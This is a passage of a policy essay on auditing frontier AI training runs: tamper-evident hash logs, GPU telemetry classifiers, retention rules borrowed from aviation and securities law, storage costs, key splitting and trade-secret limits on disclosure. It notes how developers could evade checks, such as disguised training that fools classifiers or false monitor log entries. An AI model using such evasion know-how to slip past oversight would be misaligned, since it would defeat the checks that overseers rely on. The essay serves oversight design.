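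A developer that controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash. To prevent this, it should send the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals, such as once a day. The outsider records when each hash arrives, and the developer can't then change any earlier entry without contradicting a hash the outsider holds. Each hash reveals nothing useful about the training and takes up only 32 bytes in a common format, so even a regulator with little storage or security could keep years of them.

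Arranging the hashes in a tree instead of a single chain lets an auditor check one entry without seeing the others. In a log with a million entries, the developer would need to supply only about 20 hashes along with the entry.

Neither arrangement can show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or reveal an event that was never logged. If the software recorded the monitor as on when it was off, the log would preserve the false entry. Hash chains therefore work best with records that a machine writes automatically and that an auditor can check against another source, such as a checkpoint or the scheduler's record of the same hour.

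### Evidence from the chips themselves

If an auditor doesn't trust the scheduler either, the chips may provide separate evidence. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine standard counters once a second on Nvidia GPUs, including power draw, temperature and memory use. The counters don't reveal the model's weights or data. A classifier trained on 1,404 runs could tell training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, using 30 seconds of readings at a time. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model, and that difference is hard to conceal completely.

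Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on training they had disguised as something else. It detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several GPUs, even when the disguise was new to it. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest single-GPU cases, where the person hiding the training knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked.

The results don't yet extend to a frontier cluster. The largest machines in the study had eight GPUs, while Llama 3 used up to 16,384, and the study's list of training types doesn't include reinforcement learning, which mixes training with generating answers. The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training work, so a site with 10,000 GPUs serving customers could have about 300 false alarms in any 30-second period. An auditor would have to look for groups of GPUs that stayed flagged for hours. Even then, the classifier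 would show only that the GPUs were training a model, not which model or on what data.

The method also requires counters that the chip's owner can't falsify. Rahman and Tajdari call for secure hardware to read the counters, sign the readings and protect the monitoring software. Other researchers are trying to avoid using the counters. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) measures the electricity flowing to the chip with an external probe. In experiments on a single H200 GPU, this distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) times set calculations and memory operations for signs that a chip is in use. It is meant for cases where neither the chip nor the computer controlling it can be trusted.

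### What works at frontier scale today

Several of these methods need only ordinary arithmetic, standard cryptography or records the developer already has, but the more ambitious ones still need new hardware or better evidence.

| Method | What it can test | Ready for frontier runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing tokens with chip-hours | Whether a run's declared size is plausible | Yes, though small discrepancies mean little |
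| Run register and chip-hour balance | Whether a large run is missing | Yes, for hardware the auditor knows about |
| Hash chain with outside timestamps | Whether someone edited the log later | Yes |
| Repeating loss measurements and tests on checkpoints | Whether the logs match the saved model | Yes, if the developer kept the data and software |
| Rerunning segments of training | Whether the declared data and settings produced a checkpoint | Partly; matches are approximate and forgery may be possible |
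| Classifying chip activity | Whether chips were training | Not yet |
| Shavit's full scheme | Whether any monitored chip took part in an illegal run | No; it needs secure chips and a reliable test of transcripts |

A regulator could require the first four now. They would catch careless records and many dishonest ones, but a developer could still train on undeclared chips. To address this, Shavit proposes an international directory of chip owners, which would take years to build. In the meantime, an auditor can ask cloud companies to confirm how many GPU-hours they sold to the developer, much as a financial auditor asks a bank to confirm a client's balance.

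## Setting the format, the sampling rate and the retention period

If a rule only told developers to "keep the loss curve", a developer could comply by saving one average for every 1,000 steps, rounding it to one decimal place and deleting the file a month after training. To prevent this, the rule has to specify the unit of each record, how often the software takes a reading, what information goes with it and how long the developer keeps it. US regulators of airlines and stockbrokers have long set such requirements, and parts of both sets of rules would work for training telemetry.

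### The flight recorder rule

A flight data recorder stores readings from an aircraft's instruments and controls for investigators to use after an accident. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* lists 91 parameters, such as altitude, rudder position and the state of the autopilot. The number an airliner must record depends mainly on when it was built, from 18 for some of the oldest to 88 for most built after August 2002. On many older aircraft, the airline must also record any other parameter whose sensor is already connected to the recorder, as far as capacity allows. A logging rule for AI training could likewise require a short list of measurements plus whatever else the training software already measures.

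*Appendix M to Part 121* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) gives the range, accuracy, sampling interval and resolution for each parameter a flight recorder logs. Vertical acceleration can change quickly, so the recorder samples it every 0.125 seconds at a resolution of 0.004 g. A reading every 64 seconds is enough for the altimeter's pressure setting. All the data must be synchronized to within one second.

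The same reasoning gives a specification for training loss:

- **Interval:** Many of the loss spikes in K2-Horizon's largest model lasted four steps or fewer. Logging every tenth step would catch a four-step spike only 40% of the time, so the software should log every step.
- **Resolution:** Rounding to one decimal place would completely hide that model's normal fluctuations of about 0.012, while four decimal places would show them clearly.
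- **Range:** The loss once jumped to 18, and a failed calculation can produce an error value instead of a number. The log should keep both instead of leaving a gap.

#### Smoothed data

Engineers often look at smoothed curves because raw ones are noisy. Aircraft makers smoothed sensor signals too, which caused trouble after American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York in November 2001. According to the Federal Register (2010), the recorder system had filtered the rudder data before storing it, and investigators spent a lot of time and money trying to work out how the controls had moved.

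The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first proposed to ban filtering for a list of important signals. Manufacturers objected that some of these signals are useless unless filtered; for example, the aircraft's vibration makes raw acceleration readings unreadable. The final rule restricts filtering only for the positions and forces of the flight controls. Airlines can filter even those if the recorded values still meet the accuracy requirements, or if they can reconstruct the original signal.

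Reconstruction is sometimes possible for training curves too. Suppose a dashboard shows a running average that keeps 99% of its old value at each step. If the loss has been steady at 2.00 and jumps to 4.00 for one step, the smoothed curve rises only to 2.02. Someone who knows the formula can recover the true value:

(2.02 − 0.99 × 2.00) / 0.01 = 4.00

If the developer rounds the smoothed curve to one decimal place, it stays at 2.0 and the spike is permanently lost. Raw values take up little space, so it makes sense to require them and let engineers smooth their own copies.

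#### Where the comparison fails

Airlines need to keep flight recorder data from only the last 25 hours of operation. After an accident that ends the flight, they must remove the recorder and keep its data for at least 60 days, or longer if investigators ask. This works because people know straight away when an aircraft has crashed. They may not discover a model's harmful behaviour until months after training, when a short rolling record would often be gone.

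Flight data, such as an altitude of 10,000 feet, also means much the same thing on every aircraft, but a reward of 0.8 is not comparable between two developers, or even between two of one developer's environments. Airlines must keep the documents needed to convert recorded values into ordinary units. AI developers would need an equivalent, such as a dictionary explaining what each logged series measures and how its definition has changed.

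The filtering rule took effect more than eight years after the crash of Flight 587. Training methods change too fast for such a delay, so the detailed list should be in a document that the regulator can revise every year.

### The SEC's rule for brokers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets retention periods for brokers' records in Rule 17a-4, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. Brokers must keep some core records, such as the daily list of trades, for at least six years, and many others, including internal messages about the business, for at least three. The records must be easy to reach for the first two years. The rule also deals with deliberate changes to records.

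The SEC's record-keeping rule once required brokers to store electronic records in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase. Firms complained that this forced them to build expensive systems that they used for nothing else. The SEC (2022) acknowledged that its examiners usually asked for data from the firms' working systems, which were easier to search, unless they suspected that someone had altered a record. It therefore decided to let firms use an ordinary system instead, provided that the system keeps a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, identifies the person responsible where there is one, and can recreate the original record.

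Trade groups wanted a looser standard of "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because the audit trail gives examiners a specific result to test. An auditor of training logs could run a similar test by asking the developer to change a dummy record and then produce the original.

Unalterable storage would probably suit AI developers better than it suited brokers, because developers have no good reason to edit loss values once they are recorded, while a broker's database changes with every trade. The logs are also small enough for a developer to keep both an unalterable copy and a searchable one. Unalterable storage is less suitable for checkpoints, because developers have to be able to delete most of them on schedule.

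Several other parts of Rule 17a-4 would carry over with few changes:

- The firm keeps a backup and automatically checks that its storage process is complete and accurate.
- A senior executive or an outside party signs an undertaking to produce records on request, in a usable electronic format.
- A cloud company that stores the records signs an undertaking not to obstruct the regulator.
- A firm that leaves the business keeps its records for the rest of the required period.

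The main weakness of the comparison with trading records is that a trade has two parties, so if a broker invents or omits a trade, the other party's records may expose it. Nobody outside the developer has a second copy of a reward log, so an audit trail for training also needs outside evidence, such as regular deposits of hashes with a regulator.

### What storage costs

Numerical series are very cheap to keep. A thousand series over a million steps, at 8 bytes per value, take up 8 GB.

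Checkpoints are far larger. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take 2 TB at two bytes each. To resume training exactly, engineers typically also need a more precise copy of each weight and the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps for it. These three values take four bytes each and add 12 TB, so a full checkpoint takes about 14 TB.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists hourly prices equivalent to about 2 cents a month per gibibyte (1.07 GB) for standard storage in a single region, and 0.12 cents for archive storage. The table applies these prices to one run, using assumed sizes for the event entries and reinforcement learning episodes.

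| Records kept for five years | Size | Standard storage | Archive storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 event entries of 1 KB | 0.1 GB | 11 cents | Under 1 cent |
| 1,000 numerical series | 8 GB | $9 | 54 cents |
| 1 million episodes of 1 MB | 1 TB | $1,100 | $67 |
| 20 weight-only checkpoints | 40 TB | $45,000 | $2,700 |
| 200 full checkpoints | 2,800 TB | $3.1 million | $190,000 |

Reading from archive storage costs an extra 5 cents per gibibyte, so loading all 20 weight-only checkpoints would add about $1,900. Large developers often own their storage and may pay less than these list prices. But hard drives are scarce, and the main manufacturers have already sold all their 2026 output, so new capacity could become more expensive.

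Cost is therefore not a good reason for developers to discard numbers and events. Keeping episodes is affordable too. If a run produced 100 million episodes, keeping them all in standard storage for five years would cost about $110,000, though the 1% sample in the table is probably enough for most audits.

A frontier developer could afford to store 200 full checkpoints from a single run, but the cost grows with the number of runs. With 20 such runs a year and a five-year retention period, the archive would eventually hold 280,000 TB and cost about $63 million a year in standard storage. Keeping 20 weight-only checkpoints from each run instead would cut this to about $900,000 a year.

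Thinning the checkpoints limits later audits, however, because an auditor can repeat capability tests and loss measurements with the weights alone but needs the optimizer state to rerun a stretch of training. A sensible compromise is to keep all the full checkpoints until 90 days after the run ends. Storing them for those 90 days would cost roughly $150,000. During that time the auditor can choose segments to rerun. The developer then deletes the optimizer states and most of the weights.

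### A draft specification

Every record should include the run number, branch, step, UTC time and software version. The draft below uses two main retention periods. "Long" means until five years after the developer withdraws the last model descended from the run or, for an abandoned run, five years after it ends. This is similar to the period for safety tests in New York's original RAISE bill, and often longer than the ten years from release in the EU's Code of Practice. "Short" means until 90 days after the run ends. Sampled episodes have a separate retention period of five years after the run ends.

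| Record | Unit | Interval | Extra information | Keep for | Extended by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, gradient norm, learning rate | Loss per token and per byte; the others as logged | Every step, including discarded branches | Data mixture, tokenizer, batch size | Long | Incident or investigation |
| Restarts and interventions | One entry per event | As they happen | Checkpoint, cause, changes, approver | Long | Incident or investigation |
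| Chip use | Chip-hours per job | Hourly | Chip type, cluster | Long | Unexplained gap in the compute account |
| Reward | Average for each environment, with its scale | Every step | Number of episodes; grader and instruction versions | Long | Incident or investigation |
| Separate check on reward | Share of tasks passed | Every 100 steps | Checkpoint, test version | Long | Review of a widening gap |
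| Monitor flags | Share of sampled episodes | Daily | Monitor version, share confirmed | Long | Incident or investigation |
| Safety alerts | Times to the second | Every alert | When raised, reviewed and stopped | Long | Incident or investigation |
| Capability tests | Score for each task | Every trigger point | Forecast, prompts, tools, attempts | Long | Disputed result |
| Sampled episodes | Full text, actions, files and grader records | Random 1%, with a minimum from each environment | How the software chose them | Five years after the run | Incident involving a descendant model |
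| Full checkpoints | File and hash | About 200 per run | Position in the data, random seeds | Short | Auditor's request to rerun a segment |
| Weight-only checkpoints | File and hash | About 20 per run | Parent checkpoint | Long | Incident or investigation |

The intervals are starting points, and some will need adjusting. Olmo 3.1's reinforcement learning run took 2,300 steps, so a separate check every 100 steps would give 23 results. A run with only 200 steps would need more frequent checks.

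The rule also has to specify which 20 checkpoints the developer must keep. These should always include the first and last, and those just before and after a major rollback or change of data. The auditor could choose a few more before the 90 days end.

An extension of the retention period should stop the developer from deleting logs from the run and from all the runs its starting checkpoint descends from. It should begin as soon as the developer learns of a serious incident, even if the regulator hasn't asked for it, and last until the regulator lifts it. Similarly, the flight recorder rule requires an airline to secure the recorder before anyone asks for it.

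Here is an invented entry for a rollback:

```
{
  "run": "2026-014",
  "branch": 3,
  "event": "rollback",
  "time_utc": "2026-11-18T03:42:07Z",
  "software_version": "5.2.1",
  "last_step": 81240,
  "resumed_from_step": 80000,
  "checkpoint_hash": "9f2c...",
  "settings_changed": {"learning_rate": [0.00030, 0.00024]},
  "batches_skipped": [80950, 81010],
  "cause": "unknown",
  "approved_by": "training-lead-2",
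  "previous_entry_hash": "41ab..."
}
```

The software can fill in everything except the cause and the approver. The whole entry takes up less than a kilobyte.

### Standards that already exist

A regulator could base its file format partly on existing standards. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield et al., 2021) called for standard audit trails and noted that logging standards covering the range of AI applications did not yet exist. Several standards now cover parts of the problem, but none covers a whole frontier training run.

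| Standard | What it is for | Does it cover training? | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf logging | Comparing how fast computer systems train a model to a set accuracy | Yes: settings, start and stop times, evaluation results | Rollbacks, approvals, reward hacking |
| OpenTelemetry | Moving measurements, event logs and traces between software tools | It can carry training data | Agreed names for most training measurements |
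| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging events in AI systems | Only marginally; it is mainly about systems in operation | Step-by-step training records |
| Machine-learning bills of materials, such as CycloneDX and SPDX | Listing the components of a model | Partly: datasets, parent models, some settings | Anything that changes during a run |

MLPerf's log format is the closest match. Its software writes each event as a short line with a name, a value and a time in milliseconds, and a separate program checks that the required lines are present. A regulator could keep this structure and add event types for rollbacks, grader changes and safety alerts. A bill of materials would suit the run register, because both describe what a model descends from.

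OpenTelemetry would be useful mainly for delivering the records, since a common delivery format does not make the measurements comparable. *OpenAI's Telemetry*, from the AI governance newsletter asimovaddendum, argues that regulators should build on the measurements companies already use internally, and suggests giving regulators limited access through a secure connection. Most of its examples concern conversations with a finished model, but it also mentions loss and learning rates, and the idea works equally well for training.

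Many engineers already log training with commercial tools such as Weights & Biases, which Foalem and colleagues describe as popular. The rule should let them keep using these tools, as long as the tools can export the records in an open format. Otherwise a developer that cancelled its subscription might lose access to years of logs.

Avin and colleagues warn that competitors who agree on a standard could violate antitrust law. They suggest that governments could mandate the standard, or companies could develop it through an open process.

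### The risk of theft

The strongest reason to keep fewer checkpoints is that somebody might steal them. Deleting the optimizer state offers little protection, since a thief who only wants to run the model needs just the weights. A checkpoint saved before the model is trained to refuse harmful requests can be more dangerous than the released model. Refusals don't protect the weights anyway, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*.

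The risk an archive adds depends on what the developer already stores. The weights of a model in public use have to be on many servers connected, directly or indirectly, to the internet, and a disconnected archive is easier to defend than those servers. But the archive also preserves old and abandoned models that the developer would otherwise have deleted, and some of them may have been abandoned because they were dangerous.

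A slow connection to the archive gives security staff more time to notice a theft. Copying 2 TB takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second. Gomez and colleagues list rate limits among the ways to give auditors sensitive information safely, along with tiered access and closed rooms from which auditors cannot take data. A very strict limit is workable for an archive that people rarely open.

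Encryption protects the files if a thief takes the disks, but not if the thief also gets the key. The developer can reduce that risk by splitting the key so that no single organization can use it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a standard method in 1979. Suppose the secret key is 7. The developer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It then gives out three points on the line:

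| Holder | Point |
|---|---|
| Developer | (1, 10) |
| Independent custodian | (2, 13) |
| Regulator | (3, 16) |

Any two holders can draw the line through their points and read off the key where x = 0. One holder alone can't find the key, because lines through a single point can cross that axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and slightly different arithmetic, but the principle is the same. Once the developer has destroyed its original copy of the key, a thief who broke into its systems would get the encrypted files and only one point, and so could not open them. The regulator and custodian could open the archive without the developer's consent, but only if they had a copy of the files, so the custodian should probably store one.

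Split keys are inconvenient for checkpoints that engineers still use, but they suit the 20 weight-only checkpoints that remain after the first 90 days, which the developer seldom needs by then.

The cheapest option is to delete the checkpoint and keep only its hash. This leaves no stored weights to steal, and if a copy turned up elsewhere, investigators could use the hash to match it to the run. But nobody can recover the weights from a hash, and retraining wouldn't reproduce them exactly because of rounding differences. Hashes are therefore good records of the 180 checkpoints that the developer deletes, but investigators may need the full weights of the other 20 for testing.

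An exception may be reasonable for a checkpoint so dangerous that keeping even an encrypted copy seems too risky. The developer could ask the regulator for permission to destroy it early, after an outside evaluator has tested it and deposited the results. The hash, the test results and the reasons for the decision would stay in the log.

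## Trade secrets and who may see which record

A developer could agree to keep all of these records and still object to showing them to anyone. Some of the records would save a competitor months of work, but a competitor would learn almost nothing from others. A rule that treated the whole log as a trade secret would therefore hide much that the public could safely see.

### What each record would teach a competitor

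Loss plotted against compute is probably the most revealing of the numerical series, because it shows how efficiently a developer trains. In Magic's published figures, loss fell by about a third as compute rose a thousandfold, making it roughly proportional to compute to the power of −0.06. On such a flat curve, a rival whose loss on the same text was 3% higher at the same compute would need about 60% more compute to catch up (1.03^(1/0.06) ≈ 1.6). From the curve, that rival could learn that a much better recipe existed and roughly how much it was worth spending to find it. Loss values without the compute figures reveal far less, especially if the developer measured them on private text, because the rival has nothing to compare them with.

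Data mixtures show where a developer gets its text and how much it values each source. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a court filing by Elon Musk's AI company, gives the example of legal data. Many developers might use the courts' own websites, but some may also use less obvious sources, such as the legal site Justia or the Government Publishing Office. The proportions can reveal more than the list of sources because developers often run expensive experiments to choose those proportions. Developers may also want secrecy for legal reasons. Belfield mentions the allegation that openness could reveal scraped copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits.

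Reward environments show what a developer wants its next model to do. If a company added 300 tax-preparation environments in the spring, a rival could guess that it planned to sell a tax product in the autumn. Sampled episodes are even more valuable, because a rival could use the high-reward answers and the reasoning behind them for supervised fine-tuning. A million episodes would be nearly half the number of examples Olmo 3 32B used at that stage.

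Run dates reveal release schedules, and competitors could change their own plans to launch first. Compute figures also reveal costs. But this information becomes less valuable over time. A planned end date that is sensitive in January may be worthless in June, when the model is on sale. The location of a large cluster may not stay secret for long. Belfield points out that a one-gigawatt site makes economic sense only for frontier training, and that satellite images can show its power supply.

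Counts, durations and yes-or-no answers reveal little. Examples are the number of rollbacks, the longest time between a safety alert and the model stopping, and whether a test score exceeded its forecast. The log entries behind these answers can be much more sensitive. A rival would gain little from knowing that DeepSeek's engineers intervened several times to stop loss spikes, but an entry describing either of the two fixes that worked could have saved that rival weeks.

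People can also combine individually harmless figures to work out a trade secret. Suppose a developer publishes that a run used 10 million H100 hours and 10 trillion tokens. At a typical 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per GPU, the run used about 1.44 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing that by six times the number of tokens gives about 240 billion active parameters, which the developer may have wanted to keep secret. A regulator has to consider what the public can calculate from all the published figures together.

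### What counts as a trade secret

California and US federal law protect information as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. The EU's test is very similar. A combination of public facts can qualify, so a data mixture could be a trade secret even if every website in it is public. xAI says it protects its trade secrets by requiring confidentiality agreements from all employees, limiting access by role and time, and running drills that simulate security breaches.

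By this test, a detailed curve of loss against compute is probably a trade secret if the developer has guarded it, but a count of restarts probably isn't, because it would likely have little value to a competitor. A developer can't claim secrecy for figures it has already published.

According to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, lawyers say that AI companies are turning to trade-secret suits partly because their technology has relatively little other intellectual property protection. Regulators can still obtain a record that a company calls a trade secret, but the law mainly restricts what they can do with it afterwards.

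#### *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*

The leading US case on this is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data on their safety. It sued after Congress let the agency publish some of this data and use it when assessing other companies' products. The court agreed that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Whether there was a taking depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

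| Date of submission | What the law then promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No clear guarantee of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data that the company marked as a trade secret | Yes |
| From October 1978 | Only limited secrecy, under published rules | No |

A logging law is therefore legally safer if it states who will see each record before the training run begins. A promise of secrecy is also hard to withdraw, because a government that later published the records might owe compensation. The comparison is imperfect because Monsanto received permission to sell a pesticide in return for its data, whereas developers generally do not need a licence to train a model.

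#### Confidentiality rules for officials

Anyone can request a US federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The company does not have to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. ARI relies on the Act's exemptions to protect the confidential filings it proposes. A logging rule should include a written promise of confidentiality and require developers to mark the records that the promise covers.

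Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, request only the data they strictly need, secure whatever they receive, and delete it once they no longer need it. The AI Office would therefore be a poor long-term archive, so the developer or an independent custodian would have to keep the long-term copy. The article makes an exception where EU trade-secret law permits disclosure, such as when a whistleblower exposes wrongdoing in the public interest.

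### xAI's challenge to California

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law lists 12 topics for the summary to cover, including the data's sources, the size of the datasets, how the developer cleaned them and when it collected them. It applies to models released since 2022. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without payment, compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague.

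xAI's motion contends that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" for developing and training similar models. If the company revealed details of its datasets, "competitors would immediately move to acquire the sources they are missing". Their size would help rivals find gaps in their own data, and the cleaning methods would show which data xAI thinks works best. xAI also argues that the summaries would do little for consumers, who care about how well a model performs, and that the law gives it no way to mark information as confidential.

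On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint in the order about "generalizations and hypotheticals".

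*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have published their summaries without apparent difficulty. This is a good reply to xAI, but it may also show how little a compliant summary can contain. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. Rivals and safety researchers would learn almost nothing from this. *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (MLex, 2026) reports the argument that benchmark contamination, which Marin's engineers found with GSM8K, can stay hidden when training data is undisclosed. Detecting it would take much more detail than OpenAI's broad categories provide.

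#### The free-speech claim

xAI came closer to winning on free speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that US courts apply to compelled disclosure:

- Strict scrutiny requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and few laws survive it.
- An intermediate test for commercial speech requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
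- The most lenient test allows the government to require factual, uncontroversial statements that reasonably relate to a substantial interest, unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome.

Bernal applied the intermediate test and found that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning, which was not enough to block the law. California wants the lenient test and xAI wants strict scrutiny. Popular AI reports that the Ninth Circuit appeals court heard arguments on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

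A ruling for xAI on broad free-speech grounds could threaten much more than AB 2013. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* lists the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among those at risk. Groups supporting California think this outcome is unlikely.

#### What the case means for training logs

Most of xAI's objections are to publication. A rule that lets developers file records confidentially would answer the complaint that they cannot mark anything as secret. The argument that consumers cannot use technical details does not apply to expert auditors. PPC Land notes that Bernal treated AB 2013 as a duty to inform the public directly, not to report to the government. A duty to report confidentially would probably be easier to defend, although the appeal could change this.

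Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators that any records developers must publish should contain facts instead of judgements and be connected to a product. For example, a law could require a developer to report that engineers rolled a run back 40 times, but not to state whether the training was "responsible", which is a contested judgement. Publishing details of an abandoned run might be harder to justify as consumer information, because consumers have no product to evaluate, and this is another reason to send those details to the regulator first.

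### Letting outsiders check records without taking copies

An auditor does not always need to copy a record, or even see it. Several arrangements limit what information leaves the developer, but the evidence for them varies.

#### On-site reading

Gomez and colleagues propose isolated virtual desktops with the clipboard, external drives and screen capture disabled. For the most sensitive material, such as the encryption keys for model weights, reviewers would have to work in a secure room at the developer's headquarters.

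Courts have already used a similar arrangement for training data. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case brought by authors, a 2024 order let the authors' representatives inspect the data in a secure room, on a computer without internet access. This shows that on-site inspection is practical for a large private dataset, although those reviewers were looking for copyrighted books, not safety problems.

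The main weakness is that the developer usually runs the machines the auditor works on. In 2024, during a lawsuit that newspapers had brought against OpenAI, the company's engineers accidentally erased search results that the newspapers' experts had stored on one of its machines. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested. Auditors should therefore be able to keep a protected copy of their notes and results once these have been checked for secrets.

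#### Clean teams

A clean team is a group that can see confidential information but takes no part in decisions where it could misuse that information. Companies considering a merger use clean teams to study each other's prices and costs without revealing them to their own sales staff. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues also suggest dividing the work among different auditors. One could examine reward environments while another checked the compute account, so neither would see the developer's whole training recipe.

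Clean teams are an established practice in mergers, but Brundage and colleagues cite no trial of them with frontier training records. Team members still remember what they have read, and several developers may use the same small pool of auditors. A waiting period before an auditor can work for a rival would help, though it could make auditors harder to recruit.

#### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted while a program works on it. The machine's owner cannot normally read the data inside, and outsiders can verify which program the enclave is running. An auditor could therefore test a developer's model without seeing the model or showing the developer the test.

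Developers want to keep their weights private, but evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing and proposed practices protect neither side well enough, and that evaluators' privacy has been particularly neglected. Gomez and colleagues would record everything a reviewer does in order to catch theft, but a developer that could read that record would learn what the reviewer suspected. An independent custodian could hold the record instead.

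The best evidence so far is a pilot of PySyft, software from OpenMined. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute took part, using enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips. The pilot covered only small systems that were not in production, so it doesn't show that an enclave could test a trillion-parameter checkpoint at a reasonable speed.

#### Answers without the data

Sometimes the auditor needs an answer but not the records behind it. For example, the auditor could send the developer's system a program that counts how many of 200 reward environments have a gap of more than 20 percentage points between training reward and a separate check. The system would return "7" without showing the auditor the environments. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having AI summarize material that is too sensitive to share, though the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

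This is much easier with numerical logs than with models. An ordinary computer can process the logs, so the small scale of the PySyft pilot matters less here. Confirming that the developer supplied the real logs is harder, but the system can do this by comparing the log file's hash with the one the developer deposited during training.

Repeated questions can also expose what the arrangement is meant to hide. Suppose the average reward is 0.5210 across all 200 environments and 0.5205 after leaving one out. Anyone can calculate the reward in the missing environment:

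200 × 0.5210 − 199 × 0.5205 ≈ 0.62

The system can reduce this risk by limiting the number of questions, rounding the answers, or refusing questions about very small groups.

#### Sealed deposits

In a sealed deposit, the developer encrypts records and places them with a custodian, who opens them only after an agreed event, such as a serious incident involving the model. Businesses already use a similar arrangement called source-code escrow, which gives a customer access to a program's code if its supplier goes bankrupt. This shows that the legal arrangement works for ordinary software, but not that it would work for terabytes of frontier training records.

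Sealed deposits suit records that investigators rarely need but could not replace, such as sampled episodes. Such deposits cannot provide early warning. The developer might deposit incomplete or useless files, so the custodian should open a small random sample under supervision when it receives them. The rule must also specify who decides whether an incident has occurred, because a developer with a veto could keep the deposit closed.

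### A tier for each record

The table assigns each record to the widest group that could see it without the developer giving away much of value. An auditor can see everything that goes to the regulator or the public. Auditors get more detail than the regulator because they can read records on the developer's premises without taking copies, while the regulator's copy could leak or become the subject of a freedom-of-information dispute. The regulator could still demand an auditor-tier record if it had a specific reason.

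| Record | Who sees it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rollbacks and interventions | Public, at release | Shows how troubled training was but not how engineers fixed it |
| Whether a capability score exceeded its forecast | Regulator immediately; public at release | Reveals no technique, but early news could encourage rivals to speed up |
| Number of serious safety alerts and longest time to stop | Regulator immediately; public every quarter | Tests a safeguard and has little commercial value |
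| Share of episodes in which a grader saw the reasoning | Public, at release | OpenAI and Anthropic have already published such figures |
| Hashes of logs and checkpoints | Regulator, as the developer creates them | Reveal nothing about the contents |
| Run register and total compute | Regulator; public sees dates and a compute range a year after release | Shows schedules and costs, but their value fades |
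| Capability forecasts and scores | Regulator; public sees a summary at release | Show danger early, but also what the next model can do |
| Reward-evaluation gaps and monitor flags | Regulator, with the method used | Public rankings could punish developers with better monitors |
| Chip-hours for each job | Auditor | Reveal research priorities |
| Loss, gradient norm and learning rate | Auditor | Show training efficiency and parts of the recipe |
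| Full intervention log | Auditor, with roles instead of names | Contains technical fixes |
| Data mixture and cleaning rules | Auditor; public sees a summary | Show sourcing and the results of expensive experiments |
| Reward for each environment and grader changes | Auditor, with environments under code numbers | Show product plans |
| Questions and answers from dangerous-capability tests | Auditor with suitable clearance | Could help an attacker |
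| Sampled episodes | Auditor reads a random few on site; the rest stay sealed unless an investigation opens them | Rivals could train on them |
| Checkpoints | Developer alone unless an investigation opens them; auditor can run tests but not take copies | Contain the model itself and are a target for thieves |
| Names behind the roles in the log | Developer alone unless an investigation opens them | Encourages engineers to write candidly |

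Some of these choices are debatable. A rollback count is not a trade secret just because it is embarrassing, though a developer might reasonably argue that frequent rollbacks would worry investors even if competitors learned nothing from them. Publishing the count with a short explanation should limit any misunderstanding. The case for delaying publication is stronger for a test result that could help attackers find a model's weaknesses.

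### When the public has to trust the agency

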